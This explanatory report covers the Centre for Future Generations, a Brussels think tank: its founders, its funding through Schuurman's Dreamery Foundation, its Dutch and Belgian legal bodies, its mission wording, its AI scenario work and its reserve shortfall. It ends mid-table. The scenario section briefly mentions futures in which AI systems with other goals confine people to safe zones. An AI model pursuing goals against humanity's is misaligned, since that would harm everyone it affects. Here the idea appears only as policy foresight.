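# Centre for Future Generations: founding, mission and leadership in Brussels

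## Who founded the Centre for Future Generations, and how did it come to Brussels?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a Brussels think tank that advises policymakers, mostly in the European Union, on four technologies: advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) and climate interventions such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. It calls itself a "think-and-do tank", meaning that it researches policy and campaigns for its own proposals. Two Dutch entrepreneurs, Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot, launched it in 2021 as the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG).

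Think tanks gather in Brussels because of the way the EU makes law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all legislation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, can each amend a draft, and under the ordinary procedure it becomes law only when both accept the same text. They usually settle their differences in closed negotiations that the Commission also attends. Afterwards, the Commission often writes the detailed rules and guidance. At every stage, officials and politicians have to take positions on matters they have had little time to study. Think tanks offer them reports, briefings, suggested wording and evening events with specialists. Think tanks have no vote, so their influence depends on whether people who do, or their assistants, use what they provide.

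The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says it focuses on the EU because Brussels writes rules for one of the world's largest markets. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the EU "the best available lever", though not the only one, for oversight of emerging technologies, by which it means fast-moving technologies that still lack settled rules.

### The founders

Schuurman made his fortune in open-source software, programs whose code anyone may read and reuse. He co-founded SpringSource, which the American company VMware bought in 2009, and ran Orange11, which the Danish company Trifork bought in 2012, according to Elastic's *Articles by Steven Schuurman*. He became very rich through Elastic, which sells search software. He co-founded the company and led it until 2017, and his stake was worth an estimated €800 million when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2018, according to DutchNews.nl's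 *Tech entrepreneur makes massive donation to D66 and PvdD* (2021). That article reported his gift of €1.35 million to two Dutch parties whose climate plans he liked.

Later in 2021 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very wealthy people to give away most of their wealth. In the accompanying letter, *Steven Schuurman*, Schuurman (2021) wrote that he would choose causes by their likely impact and not by what "pulls on my heartstrings". He named the climate crisis, pandemics, and the threats from emerging technologies such as bio-engineering and artificial intelligence. This is the reasoning of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out where money and effort do the most good, and the foundation through which he gives professes the same principles. The letter shows that technological risk was already among his priorities in ICFG's first year, alongside climate,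 though it is not a founding document, since the Giving Pledge announced his signature in December 2021, some nine months after ICFG's launch.

CFG's profile page *Steven Schuurman* gives a narrower reason for his involvement. It says that technology often moves too fast for the public sector to keep up, and that he co-founded CFG to close this gap in knowledge. He and Marietje Schaake, by then a colleague at ICFG, made the same case in a March 2024 article for the commentary site Project Syndicate. They urged European policymakers to study technologies while they are still in development, because waiting until they reach the market "is waiting too long".

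De Groot was a police officer in Rotterdam before he became a campaign leader for Sea Shepherd, the marine conservation group that confronts whaling and sealing crews directly. He was a member from 2007 to 2012, according to The Independent's *The conversation*, an interview with him about his memoir, *Hunting the Hunters*. In it he recounts an attempt to reach a seal hunt in Namibia by night, which ended with the police chasing his team over the hills and the team leaving the country. He later co-founded ShadowView, which flew drones to find poachers in South Africa. Asked why ShadowView worked so closely with other organisations when Sea Shepherd had not, he said the newer kind of activism was "all about collaboration", with small groups each filling a niche.

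According to Centre for Future Generations' *Laurens de Groot*, his path from activism to EU technology policy began when he took part in a successful campaign for a party in the Dutch House of Representatives. The experience reportedly impressed him with the power of policy and led him to conclude that lasting change needs legislation. CFG does not name the party or the year, so this is hard to check. Outside sources confirm his years as an activist, but the account of his turn to policy comes only from CFG.

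The two men were also connected before CFG through Smart Parks, a conservation technology group. CFG credits de Groot with founding it, among other organisations, and Schuurman sat on the board of its foundation from 2018 to 2021.

### From Rotterdam to Brussels

The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) launched in March 2021, according to its *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), which gives the fullest dated account of its early years. For the first year it can't have been much more than a plan and some legal groundwork, because ICFG dates the start of its operations to March 2022, when it recruited its first team members and opened an office in Rotterdam. In May 2023 it set up a non-profit association under Belgian law, and in September 2023 it opened its headquarters on the Avenue des Arts in Brussels, at the edge of the EU quarter.

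CFG's later accounts describe its early years differently. Centre for Future Generations' *Our mission* says the founders "conceived the idea" in 2021 and the organisation became operational a year later, which broadly fits the governance plan. But Centre for Future Generations' *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world*, a post from the end of 2024, says CFG "got started in late 2023" with a handful of early staff.

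These dates don't really contradict each other. The founders decided to begin in March 2021, the first hires followed in March 2022, and the organisation arrived in Brussels in September 2023. "Late 2023" most likely refers to the Brussels operation, since ICFG had by then been employing people for a year and a half. The starting point affects how fast the growth looks. In the post, CFG counted almost 40 experts and fellows and more than 50 publications after twelve months, but reaching that size took more than two and a half years from the first hires in Rotterdam.

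### A Dutch foundation and a Belgian association

Since May 2023 CFG has consisted of two legal bodies. The parent is a Dutch *stichting*, or foundation. Dutch law defines a stichting as a legal person without members that uses its capital for a purpose written into its statutes, according to *Country profile Netherlands* by Philea, an association of European foundations. Because a stichting has no members, its board is in charge, and CFG's board appoints and dismisses its own board members. The stichting also has ANBI status, the Dutch tax category for bodies that devote at least 90% of their spending to the public good. Donors can deduct their gifts from tax, and the foundation pays no tax on receiving them.

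The second body is a Belgian non-profit association (*vzw* in Dutch, *asbl* in French). The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) describes how the two divide the work. The stichting takes in donations and passes money on to the vzw, which employs staff and carries out activities in line with the stichting's purpose. CFG attributes the arrangement to "administrative reasons", which is plausible because the charitable status is Dutch and most of the work happens in Brussels.

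The founders retain control of the Belgian vzw, whose board has two members: de Groot and the stichting, which Schuurman represents. The stichting's own board has four members, including Schuurman as chair and de Groot, and CFG planned to expand it to five in 2026.

### Who paid for it

The International Center for Future Generations wrote in its 2023 governance plan that the Dreamery Foundation would provide its basic funding of €2 million a year for the first five years.

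Dreamery is Schuurman's charity. NL Times (2025), in a report on Dutch party donations, calls it his non-profit, and CFG describes Dreamery's money as part of his philanthropy. According to the foundation's Dutch-language policy plan, *Beleidsplan 2026-2028* (The Dreamery Foundation, 2025), Dreamery dates from 17 September 2020, six months before ICFG's launch. Schuurman chairs the board, and the other two members are de Groot and a company, Clavis Family Services, which handles day-to-day management. Schuurman and de Groot make the first selection of causes, agree targets with recipients and follow up on progress, but a majority of the board must approve each grant.

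In late 2025, CFG's two founders had enough votes on Dreamery's board to approve a grant to CFG. The policy plan has no rule about stepping aside from such a vote, though the foundation's statutes may. It is not unusual for a rich founder to fund his own project through his own foundation, but it means Dreamery's support is not evidence that an independent donor assessed the idea in 2021 and found it worth €10 million.

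The two foundations also have similar formal objectives and rules, probably because whoever drafted ICFG's papers worked from Dreamery's. CFG's *Standard form publication requirement Fundraising institutions (ANBI)* gives its objective as helping to keep the earth viable "for future generations of people and animals", in particular by combating climate change and biodiversity loss and by managing the risks of AI-related, biological and nuclear technologies. Dreamery's objective differs by only a few words, mainly because Dreamery supports initiatives, while CFG may also start and run them. Both foundations require an odd number of board members, at least three, and both let the managing director act alone on commitments of up to €50,000.

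CFG was also a very large commitment for Dreamery. For its first five years, Dreamery received €5 million a year in basic funding and put a fifth of that into an endowment, leaving €4 million a year for grants and a reserve. A promise of €2 million a year to one recipient would have taken half of what was left. Dreamery still counts itself among CFG's most important donors.

In its *Funding principles*, CFG credits its seed funding to Dreamery and the Tanka Foundation, and says this money covers baseline costs for the first five years. It names the same two funders in its policy plan of November 2025. ICFG had mentioned only Dreamery in September 2023, so either Tanka joined after that or ICFG left it out. CFG does not say in either of the later documents how much Tanka gave or who is behind it. The record gives only Tanka's name, whereas Dreamery can be traced to a named person with a public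 fortune.

### The first senior recruits

ICFG's two founders were entrepreneurs who had not made careers in the EU institutions, and they needed people who had. On 12 December 2022, ICFG announced the first, Marietje Schaake, as practice lead (head of one field of work) for the governance of emerging technology. The press release has a Brussels dateline, although ICFG had no headquarters there until nine months later. According to the release, *Marietje Schaake joins ICFG as practice lead for emerging technology governance* (2022), she had been a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, working on trade, foreign policy and technology, and had founded the Parliament's intergroup on the Digital Agenda for Europe. An intergroup is an informal group of members from different parties who share an interest. It has no legislative powers, but its organiser gets to know members across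 the Parliament who care about the subject. Schaake had sat for D66, the larger recipient of Schuurman's party donations in 2021.

She also kept two posts at Stanford University when she joined, one at its Cyber Policy Center and one at its institute for human-centred AI. Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…*, a source outside CFG, describes the same career and adds a seat on the executive committee of the UN's advisory body on AI. She had so many commitments that she is unlikely to have been a full-time manager, and CFG now lists her as a senior fellow. In a later release, ICFG said her task was to help build up the organisation and its governance programme.

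That later release, the International Center for Future Generations' *Pawel Swieboda joins ICFG as practice lead for neurotechnology*, is dated 20 September 2023, the month the headquarters opened. Paweł Świeboda had been director general of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year, EU-funded research programme that brought together neuroscientists and computer scientists from across Europe, and chief executive of Ebrains, the digital research infrastructure that grew out of it. ICFG said he had also worked at the European Commission, but did not name his post. His job was to build the neurotechnology programme with Maria Koomen, the governance lead, starting with the legal, ethical and social questions the technology raises.

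The two appointments complemented each other. Schaake knew how members of Parliament handle technology files. Świeboda had run a large European science programme and knew first-hand the research behind one of ICFG's subjects, which matters for an organisation that offers to explain new science to politicians.

### A new name

ICFG became the Centre for Future Generations at the end of 2024. The post announcing the change is undated, but its author, communications chief Rowan Emslie, placed it just after the confirmation of the new Commission, which Parliament approved on 27 November 2024. Emslie said the timing reflected the start of a new legislative cycle. After "extensive testing and workshopping", the organisation had decided to simplify its name and keep "future generations" at the centre of it. Emslie added that hardly anyone remembers a four-letter initialism.

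CFG introduced a new website and visual style along with the new name. Emslie wrote that CFG wanted to draw attention to the effects of technology on people and communities, and described the style as "no navy blue, no pictures of buildings". Navy blue and buildings are typical of the covers of Brussels policy organisations. The legal entities stayed the same, with the stichting keeping its Dutch tax and trade-register numbers and the Belgian association keeping its registration.

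## What does it say it is for, and how has that changed?

CFG has stated its purpose differently in three official documents. The broadest statement is its statutory objective of keeping the earth viable for future "people and animals". CFG still gives this objective in its *Standard form publication requirement* for 2025, the yearly disclosure that its ANBI status requires.

CFG works on only part of this objective. It has no programme on biodiversity or nuclear technology, although the objective names both. Its climate programme deals with deliberate interventions in the climate. The objective doesn't mention neurotechnology, but the words "including but not limited to" allow for it. The objective sets the limits of what the foundation may do, so it's a poor guide to what the staff work on.

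In its governance plan of September 2023, the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) wrote that if legislators could not deal with new technologies, the result would be a "catastrophic, or even existential threat" to democratic processes and even to humanity. An existential threat usually means one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. ICFG made long-term thinking one of its four strategic principles and warned that there were "no quick wins" in this field. It wanted a "paradigm shift" in which whole societies would learn to weigh the long-term consequences of their actions.

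The third statement, in the 2026–2028 policy plan that the board approved on 4 November 2025, is narrower and calmer. It gives the mission of the Centre for Future Generations as helping policymakers "anticipate and govern rapid technological change". The Centre wants powerful technologies to help with "the challenges of our time" while people keep their lives, autonomy, rights and freedoms. The plan does not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic", and it does not mention animals, which the statutory objective includes.

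The practical aim has changed less than the language. In 2023, ICFG already wanted to equip EU policymakers to "rapidly address technological change" and cared about rights and the rule of law. CFG dropped the argument that humanity's survival might be at stake and gave more room to economic opportunity. The new plan presents biotechnology as a chance for Europe to hold an industry's whole value chain, from raw materials to services.

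CFG deliberately removed the word "existential" from at least one sentence. In 2023, ICFG wrote that future research might reveal "existential risks of which we are currently unaware". The 2025 plan repeats the sentence almost word for word but replaces "existential risks" with "risks of emerging technologies". CFG does not explain the change, and in the plan's version log it notes only that the new document supersedes the old one.

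The documents therefore show that CFG changed its wording and emphasis, but not that it changed its beliefs. CFG kept using the word "existential" elsewhere. It says in its *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, written in the autumn of 2025 or the following winter, that its proposals address "long-term existential risks". It also calls advanced AI with the wrong goals "an existentially dangerous event" in the published method for its AI scenarios.

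### From five technologies to four

CFG says it picks technologies that can have an "asymmetric impact on a global scale", are developing at an accelerating or even exponential rate, and lack clear governance frameworks. It doesn't define "asymmetric", but its climate programme suggests the word refers to one actor being able to affect everyone else. The programme deals mainly with solar radiation modification (SRM), which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. A single government or company could try this and alter the weather for everyone.

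Neurotechnology is a good example of a field with weak rules. In a 2025 survey of 271 neurotechnology companies, CFG found firms selling brain-sensing wearables as wellness gadgets, outside the rules for medical devices. Advanced AI fits this criterion less neatly, because the EU already has an AI Act. In *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, CFG argues that the Act covers only part of the problem and could tie institutions to rules that don't match how AI develops.

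In 2023, ICFG listed five technologies as the "most pressing and underserved challenges": advanced AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology, climate engineering and quantum technologies. By November 2025, quantum technologies were no longer on the list. CFG's criteria explain why it included the other four, but it gives no reason in the new plan for dropping quantum. CFG's current profile still lists advanced AI, although the existing AI portfolio is moving to an independent foundation called Arq, according to a notice beside Centre for Future Generations' *CFG announces Climate Horizons Fellowship*.

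ICFG also had two programmes that cut across all the technologies, one on governance and one on foresight, the structured study of several possible futures. Thomas Lingard, who became chief executive in March 2025, wrote in the annual report that CFG had moved both practices into the four technology programmes during his first year. He also reported the launch of an Incubator, now CFG's only cross-cutting programme.

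It is slightly unclear when the Incubator started. Lingard counts it among the changes of his first year, which ran until March 2026, but in its November 2025 plan CFG still intended to set it up in 2026. Both could be right if it opened in the winter of 2025–26.

The CFG Incubator houses short projects on subjects outside the main programmes. Velislava Petrova, then chief programme officer, explained in the centre's *New CFG Incubator tackles tech policy questions outside the agenda* that by the time an issue reaches the formal agenda, there is often already less room to shape it. One of the first two projects examines how Europe can build data centres without locking itself into fossil fuels, and the other examines how public institutions can use technology to work faster while staying accountable. CFG also wants the projects to be "fundable" and to give donors something specific to support.

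### Anticipate, inform, influence

CFG divides its work into three stages: anticipate, inform and influence. In an earlier version of its About page, CFG described anticipating as working out a technology's possible effects on society, so that policymakers can decide what to deal with first. Informing meant explaining how the technology works, how much is uncertain and how politically contested it may be. Influencing meant shaping the response, whether a regulation, a standard, an investment or a new institution. The earlier page also contained a "firm commitment to evidence, intergenerational equity, and democracy", which CFG left out when it shortened the text in 2026.

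The clearest example of all three stages is *Advanced AI: possible futures*, a set of five scenarios that CFG published in summer 2025. Its team began in August 2024 by listing 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then looked for ones that were reasonably independent of one another. The team dropped job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on how well AI can work by itself, which another factor already covered.

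The team turned each of the nine remaining factors into a yes-or-no question. For example, it asked whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, too many to write up. The team went through pairs and triplets of answers and threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would then have too little reason to race. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and sent drafts to outside experts.

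Some of these exclusions were editorial choices. The team left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It said this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That's a defensible way to prepare for misuse, but it means the set isn't a fair sample of what might happen with open models.

The 20 outside experts came from academia, civil society and government, and CFG excluded people with direct industry ties. The team had assumed an arms race would end in acute conflict, but after the experts commented, it added an ending in which the rival powers settle into a long standoff. Several of the experts worked for groups that study rapid AI progress or its dangers, including two from the AI Futures Project, which published its own scenario of very fast progress, *AI 2027*. CFG concedes that some perspectives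 may be underrepresented.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) classifies the five finished scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario has two possible endings. In Plateau, progress stalls, leading either to a "bright winter" of cheap, useful, modest tools or to a wave of cyberattacks after hackers strip the safeguards from a freely available model. In Take-off, AI systems automate AI research, and people end up either prosperous under machine stewardship or confined to safe zones by machines with other goals.

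The team decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted readers to take them all seriously. But this gives a minister with a limited budget no help in deciding which future deserves the most money. The dates in the stories also become outdated quickly. Plateau has capabilities levelling off by late 2026, and that has not happened.

### Testing a policy

CFG wants officials to use the scenarios to stress-test policies, which foresight specialists also call wind-tunnelling. *Policy Stress-testing*, a workshop guide on the British government's website, sets out the usual order: introduce the scenarios, introduce or invent the policy options, test each option against every scenario, and discuss the results. Officials look for policies that would work in every scenario, or for changes that would make a weak policy do so.

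The example of a ban on publishing powerful AI models shows why this is useful. In the bad ending of Plateau, governments pass such a ban only after criminals have used open models to cripple companies and town halls, so an earlier ban might have prevented much harm. In the Big AI scenario, restrictions on open models help a handful of American firms take control of the market. An official who had read only the first scenario would probably support the ban, but after reading both might look for a narrower measure, such as funding research that makes open models harder to misuse.

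CFG ran a larger test itself. For Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026, evaluators rated more than forty policy options for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five scenarios. They also gave their confidence in each option and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty. One of them would harmonise insolvency law and financial rules across the EU so that AI companies could raise money more easily:

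| Scenario | What happens | How useful the capital markets reform would be |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and open models spread | Valuable for funding the use of AI, but less urgent |
| Big AI | A few firms control the best systems | Critical |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete for strategic advantage | Critical |
| Diplomacy | An AI incident or evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to cooperate | Important, because Europe would bring more to the talks |
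| Take-off | AI automates its own research | Essential for raising money quickly |

The reform passes easily, but it isn't a very demanding test of the method. More capital is useful in almost any future, and the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which CFG cites, had already called for a similar reform. The test also wasn't independent. CFG drew the long list largely from its own research, and the twenty remaining options include a CERN for AI, a public research institute it was already campaigning for. The options may still be good, but the exercise is better evidence of how CFG ranks its own ideas than of what an outside panel would choose.

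CFG used the scenarios to inform and influence the officials it wrote them for. *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, CFG's final report on a $30,000 grant, describes briefings for staff of the European Commission, national governments and international organisations, whose questions fed into later updates. CFG also drew on the project to ask governments for more technical expertise, quicker policymaking and better foresight, the last of which it also offers them.

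### What "future generations" adds

CFG's name implies that somebody should act for people who don't exist yet, since they can't vote, lobby or answer a consultation. In the 2026–2028 plan, this idea comes under compassion, one of three stated values, where CFG says it takes a long-term view and will "empathise with the needs of future generations". The values are meant to guide how colleagues treat each other and the tone they take with outsiders.

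CFG chooses projects using what it calls its impact framework. Staff consider the whole life of a policy, the chance to make an outsized difference on neglected risks and opportunities, and the likelihood of shaping political priorities. They don't have to consider how a project would affect people born decades from now. A project on a neglected risk may well help those people, but it would meet the criteria equally well if all the benefits went to people alive now.

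In its submission to the European Commission's consultation on a strategy for fairness between generations, CFG called future generations "Europe's democratic blindspot" and made thirteen headline recommendations. Two of them would give future people a distinct place in government. The first is mandatory assessments of how technology, climate and economic policies would affect later generations, covering both the harms they might suffer and the benefits they would lose if Europe held back. The second is permanent citizens' assemblies, along with work on ways to represent nature and future generations.

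On SRM, the centre argues that today's governments should fund public research before private companies develop the technology for profit, so that future decision-makers know enough to choose for themselves. It also proposes that Europe speed up protective technologies and hold back those that could do irreversible harm, again to keep choices open.

Most of the other recommendations concern present-day technology policy. CFG asks for a digital enforcement agency, faster public procurement, a neurotechnology strategy and a stronger biotechnology industry. It also proposes special zones where data centres would get a single permit within 180 days. It says this would strengthen "digital sovereignty for future generations", but the reference to future generations does not change the proposal. These policies might benefit people for decades, as might most sensible public investment.

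Other campaigners asked for more institutional changes. Kuslits's *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* lists the demands of the Future Generations Initiative, a coalition of European civil society groups: a dedicated working party in the Council, fairness indicators in the EU's yearly review of national economic policies, and liaison offices in the member states. Each would give specific officials an ongoing duty. CFG's assessments would do something similar inside the policy process, but on representation CFG only asked the EU to explore the options.

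The European Commission published its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* on 5 March 2026. Its stated aim is to share benefits and responsibilities fairly "across age groups", which puts much of the emphasis on people already alive. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) welcomed the strategy in its commentary *Europe is finally thinking about the future*, but complained that the strategy treated new technologies "almost entirely as economic opportunities". That complaint is partly at odds with CFG's own submission, in which it had asked for more computing capacity and a "European BioPower", though it paired those requests with safeguards.

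In the commentary, CFG also makes its plainest case for considering people not yet born, because SRM could affect weather and farming for centuries and those who would live with the results have no say in whether it happens. CFG's most specific request concerns the Futures Balance Tool, an AI system the EU is developing to help officials think through long-term consequences. CFG wants the designers to make the tool look for plausible developments that officials have overlooked, because with a model built only on today's assumptions, Europe would keep regulating technologies after they have changed people's lives.

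## Who leads it, and how have its staff and budget changed?

The board of the Dutch foundation appoints its own members and CFG's chief executive, who runs the organisation with a management team. According to CFG's 2026–2028 policy plan, the chief executive serves for an indefinite period and develops the strategy and programmes, while the board oversees that work.

The chief executive can commit up to €50,000 alone, equal to about two and a half days of the foundation's spending in 2025. Larger commitments presumably need two board members, because under the plan a board member can represent the foundation only together with another.

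### The board

Steven Schuurman chairs the board. The secretary is Cressida Pollock, who advises on climate change and sustainable economies and has worked in business and philanthropy, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The treasurer is Ian Goldin, a professor who studies technology, development and globalisation. They were the only board members in November 2025, when they approved a plan to add two more, including Laurens de Groot.

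De Groot joined the board first. In its ANBI form for 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists him as a fourth member without a specific office. His joining briefly broke CFG's rule that the board must have an odd number of members.

In 2026 the Centre for Future Generations announced the fifth member, who had spent 30 years at the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares and advises on policy. This fills a gap, because CFG's profiles of the other four mention no career in the EU institutions, the main audience for its work.

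All members of CFG's board have equal votes, so the two founders can't outvote the other three. The founders have more control over the Belgian association and Dreamery. The other three CFG board members also owe their seats to a board that Schuurman chairs. They may receive expenses or a modest attendance fee, but the founder may not.

### From Annika Brack to Thomas Lingard

Annika Brack was chief executive before Thomas Lingard, who took over in March 2025. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) announcement, *CFG Board appoints Thomas Lingard as CEO*, does not mention Brack or identify who was running the organisation when the board chose him. In it, Schuurman said Lingard was the right person to build on CFG's early successes.

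Lingard had spent most of his career at Unilever, the consumer goods company. He joined in 1999 as a graduate trainee in finance and IT and stayed for six years, according to the University of Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, which he has advised. He was then deputy director of Green Alliance, a British environmental think tank, for two years. In 2010 he returned to Unilever, where he worked under three chief executives and rose to global head of sustainability.

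At Unilever, he launched the company's Sustainable Living Plan and founded a team to influence international policy on climate and development, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's page *Thomas Lingard*. He also drew up two climate transition plans that Unilever put to its shareholders.

Lingard's background is unusual for the head of a technology think tank. He knew how to run campaigns inside a very large organisation and how to get a policy argument in front of governments. He has studied AI ethics, philosophy and development management, but he did not come from AI, biotechnology or neuroscience. He would have to rely on his programme directors for technical knowledge, which makes the turnover among them in 2026 more important.

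In his statement on joining, Lingard called the rise of advanced technologies "exciting and terrifying in equal measure" and said questions of governance are fundamentally questions of power. He praised the EU for balancing innovation with citizens' rights.

Besides reorganising the programmes and launching the Incubator, Lingard began looking for a wider range of donors. In the annual report he introduced in July 2026, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says this is necessary for its long-term survival. Under Lingard, CFG also moved in January 2026 from the Avenue des Arts to Norrsken House on the Rue du Commerce, a shared building for people working on social problems.

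### Counting the staff

CFG has published several staff figures, but they measure different things:

| Period | CFG's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | "A handful" | Early staff members |
| Late 2024 | Almost 40 | Experts and fellows |
| 2025 | 35 | Full-time equivalent staff, averaged over the year |

The first two come from the Centre for Future Generations' post introducing its new name, and the third from the annual report. Two people on half-time contracts count as one full-time equivalent, whereas "experts and fellows" counts each person, including fellows who may give CFG only a few days a month.

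CFG's staff probably grew in 2025, because its spending rose by almost half that year. The two headcounts, 40 and then 35, do not show that it shrank. CFG could have provided a consistent series by filling in the ANBI form's optional box for the average number of paid staff, but it left the box empty for both 2024 and 2025.

Personnel costs are a better guide, although they cover only people employed by the Dutch foundation. They roughly tripled in two years, from €0.64 million in 2023 to €1.20 million in 2024 and €1.97 million in 2025. The Belgian association also employs staff. In its annual report, CFG reports spending €3.9 million in 2025 on salaries, contractors and people hired through outside employment firms, about twice the figure in the foundation's form. This was 53% of all spending.

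Programme delivery cost another €1.5 million, and the rest went on support functions and other costs. In CFG's breakdown of the same total by purpose, just under half went directly on projects, including staff time, and a similar share went on core costs. CFG counts leadership, finance, the office, communications and public affairs as core. Some of the spending on communications and public affairs is closer to programme work than to overhead, because CFG exists partly to persuade people.

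### Three years of accounts

The foundation's income doubled between 2023 and 2025, but its spending rose to more than three and a half times its 2023 level. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the Centre for Future Generations' *Standaardformulier publicatieplicht*, the Dutch version of the ANBI form, and the 2025 figures come from the English version. The last column shows the reserve divided by that year's spending.

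| Year | Income | Spending | Result | Reserve on 31 December | Spending the reserve would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2,660,000 | €1,962,502 | +€697,498 | €3,882,513 | Almost two years |
| 2024 | €3,730,060 | €4,796,626 | −€1,066,566 | €2,815,947 | About seven months |
| 2025 | €5,416,507 | €7,121,698 | −€1,705,191 | €464,976 | About 24 days |

CFG built up most of this reserve very early. Subtracting the 2023 surplus from the reserve at the end of that year leaves about €3.2 million, which is roughly what the foundation must have held at the end of 2022, ten months after it began employing people. It did not yet have enough staff to spend money as fast as Dreamery had promised to provide it.

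Most of the later growth went through Brussels. The foundation's largest expense is "gifts", which rose from €0.84 million in 2023 to €4.77 million in 2025, when they made up two thirds of its spending. CFG does not list the recipients in the form, but most of the money presumably went to the Belgian association.

This makes some of the other lines in the form misleading. For 2025 the foundation entered €939,563 under lobbying and advocacy and nothing under research, although the gifts pay for researchers in Brussels. The form does not break down what the recipients did with the money, so these entries don't show that CFG lobbies and does no research.

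CFG would not necessarily have had to close when the 24 days ran out in late January 2026, because grants come in during the year and the Belgian association may hold money of its own. But the foundation had far less room for a late or cancelled grant than a year earlier. At the end of 2025 it had €0.96 million in the bank and owed €1.03 million in the short term, compared with €5.07 million in the bank and €2.35 million owed at the end of 2024.

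### A gap in the reserve

CFG's reserve fell by €645,780 more in 2025 than that year's deficit. Subtracting the deficit from the reserve at the end of 2024 gives €1,110,756, but CFG reports €464,976 at the end of 2025. The same calculation for 2024 matches the reported reserve exactly.

CFG's note under the balance sheet only repeats the size of the reserve. The missing money did not go into a separate earmarked reserve, because the balance sheet has none. A correction to an earlier year's accounts could produce such a gap, and such corrections are ordinary. But the missing amount is larger than the remaining reserve, so CFG should have briefly explained it.

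There is a smaller mismatch between the form and the annual report, where CFG reports spending of €7.28 million and income of €5.58 million. Both figures are about €160,000 higher than in the form, so the deficit is nearly the same. This is most likely because the annual report covers both legal bodies, and the Belgian association raised and spent about €160,000 itself.

### Was the drop planned?

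In its annual report, CFG calls the shortfall "a planned use of our continuity reserve", meaning money set aside to keep the organisation going if income falls short. CFG says it used the reserve to expand before it had confirmed the income to pay for it.

CFG's earlier form for 2024 supports this. In it, CFG wrote that the foundation was still building up and hiring, so a buffer was "still desirable", but that the board expected to reduce it significantly over time. CFG had thus announced the expected reduction before the 2025 accounts were complete, without specifying how low the reserve should go or how quickly. In the November 2025 policy plan, the board promised to keep reserves at a "prudent level" to ensure continuity, again without giving a number. Eight weeks later, the reserve equalled 24 days of spending.

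CFG also changed the name of the reserve. In the Dutch form, it entered the €2,815,947 held at the end of 2024 under "other reserves", and in the form for 2025 it entered the same amount under "continuity reserve". CFG had therefore saved most of the money before it adopted the label used in the annual report.

CFG can't repeat its 2025 deficit of €1.7 million, which was more than three times what remained in the reserve. To break even, it would have to raise income by about 31% or cut spending by about 24% from 2025 levels. In July 2026 CFG said it was aiming for more income while "stabilizing" at its present size, and moving away from relying on reserves. The board also planned to start regular reviews in 2026 of the main risks to CFG, including those to its financial stability.

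### Arq and the AI programme that stayed

CFG's largest organisational change of 2026 was giving up its existing AI portfolio. CFG announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that its board had decided to turn the portfolio into a new foundation, Arq, led by Max Reddel. Reddel had led the AI programme and had been with CFG since November 2022, before it had an office in Brussels.

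The announcement is undated but probably came after 2 March 2026, because an index of posts on the Centre for Future Generations website runs to that date and does not list it.

CFG says it made the move because preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the EU institutions. It argues that a field moving so fast "warrants its own dedicated institutional home". CFG does not present the move as a way to save money, and mentions finances only to say that Arq will be financially and operationally independent.

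The explanation is plausible, because AI policy in 2026 changed from month to month, and a specialist group can follow it without also having to cover brain sensors and sunlight reflection. But the explanation fits less well with CFG's decision to continue its own AI work. If AI needs a dedicated organisation, CFG has to find AI work that Arq will not do better.

In its November 2025 policy plan, CFG said its AI work would centre on a CERN for AI and did not mention a separate foundation. The board approved this three-year plan but decided on the spin-out within months.

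CFG names only Reddel as moving to Arq. Others probably went too, since CFG describes the work of "a substantial team" and wishes "them" success.

Luka Ignac became interim director for advanced AI at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). According to CFG, he works on how AI and world politics together affect security and defence policy, governance and international cooperation. Arq will work on whether institutions and societies are ready for the most advanced systems. The two subjects overlap a good deal, because a government preparing for very capable AI will also have to think about defence and foreign policy.

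The annual report also hints at where CFG's remaining AI work may go. In it, CFG says it wants to examine how much an AI system should decide for itself, in what setting, and who checks that delegation, with examples from welfare claims to military targeting. The report also describes CFG's Enforcement Tracker, which follows how the EU applies its privacy, platform and AI laws. A programme focused on human control and enforcement would be easier to distinguish from Arq than one focused on AGI.

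### Other changes at the top

Reddel was one of four senior people listed on CFG's leadership page in December 2025 but not on the later 2026 version. In December, CFG had an executive team of three (Lingard, Velislava Petrova and Rowan Emslie), with seven directors listed below them. The table compares those ten people with the eight on the 2026 page.

| Area | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
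| Chief executive | Thomas Lingard | Thomas Lingard |
| All programmes, and biosecurity | Velislava Petrova | Nobody listed |
| Communications | Rowan Emslie | Rowan Emslie |
| Public affairs | Lara Natale | Lara Natale |
| Relations with donors | Thomas Legge | Thomas Legge |
| Advanced AI | Max Reddel | Luka Ignac (interim) |
| Biotechnology | Ashley Noriega | Ashley Noriega |
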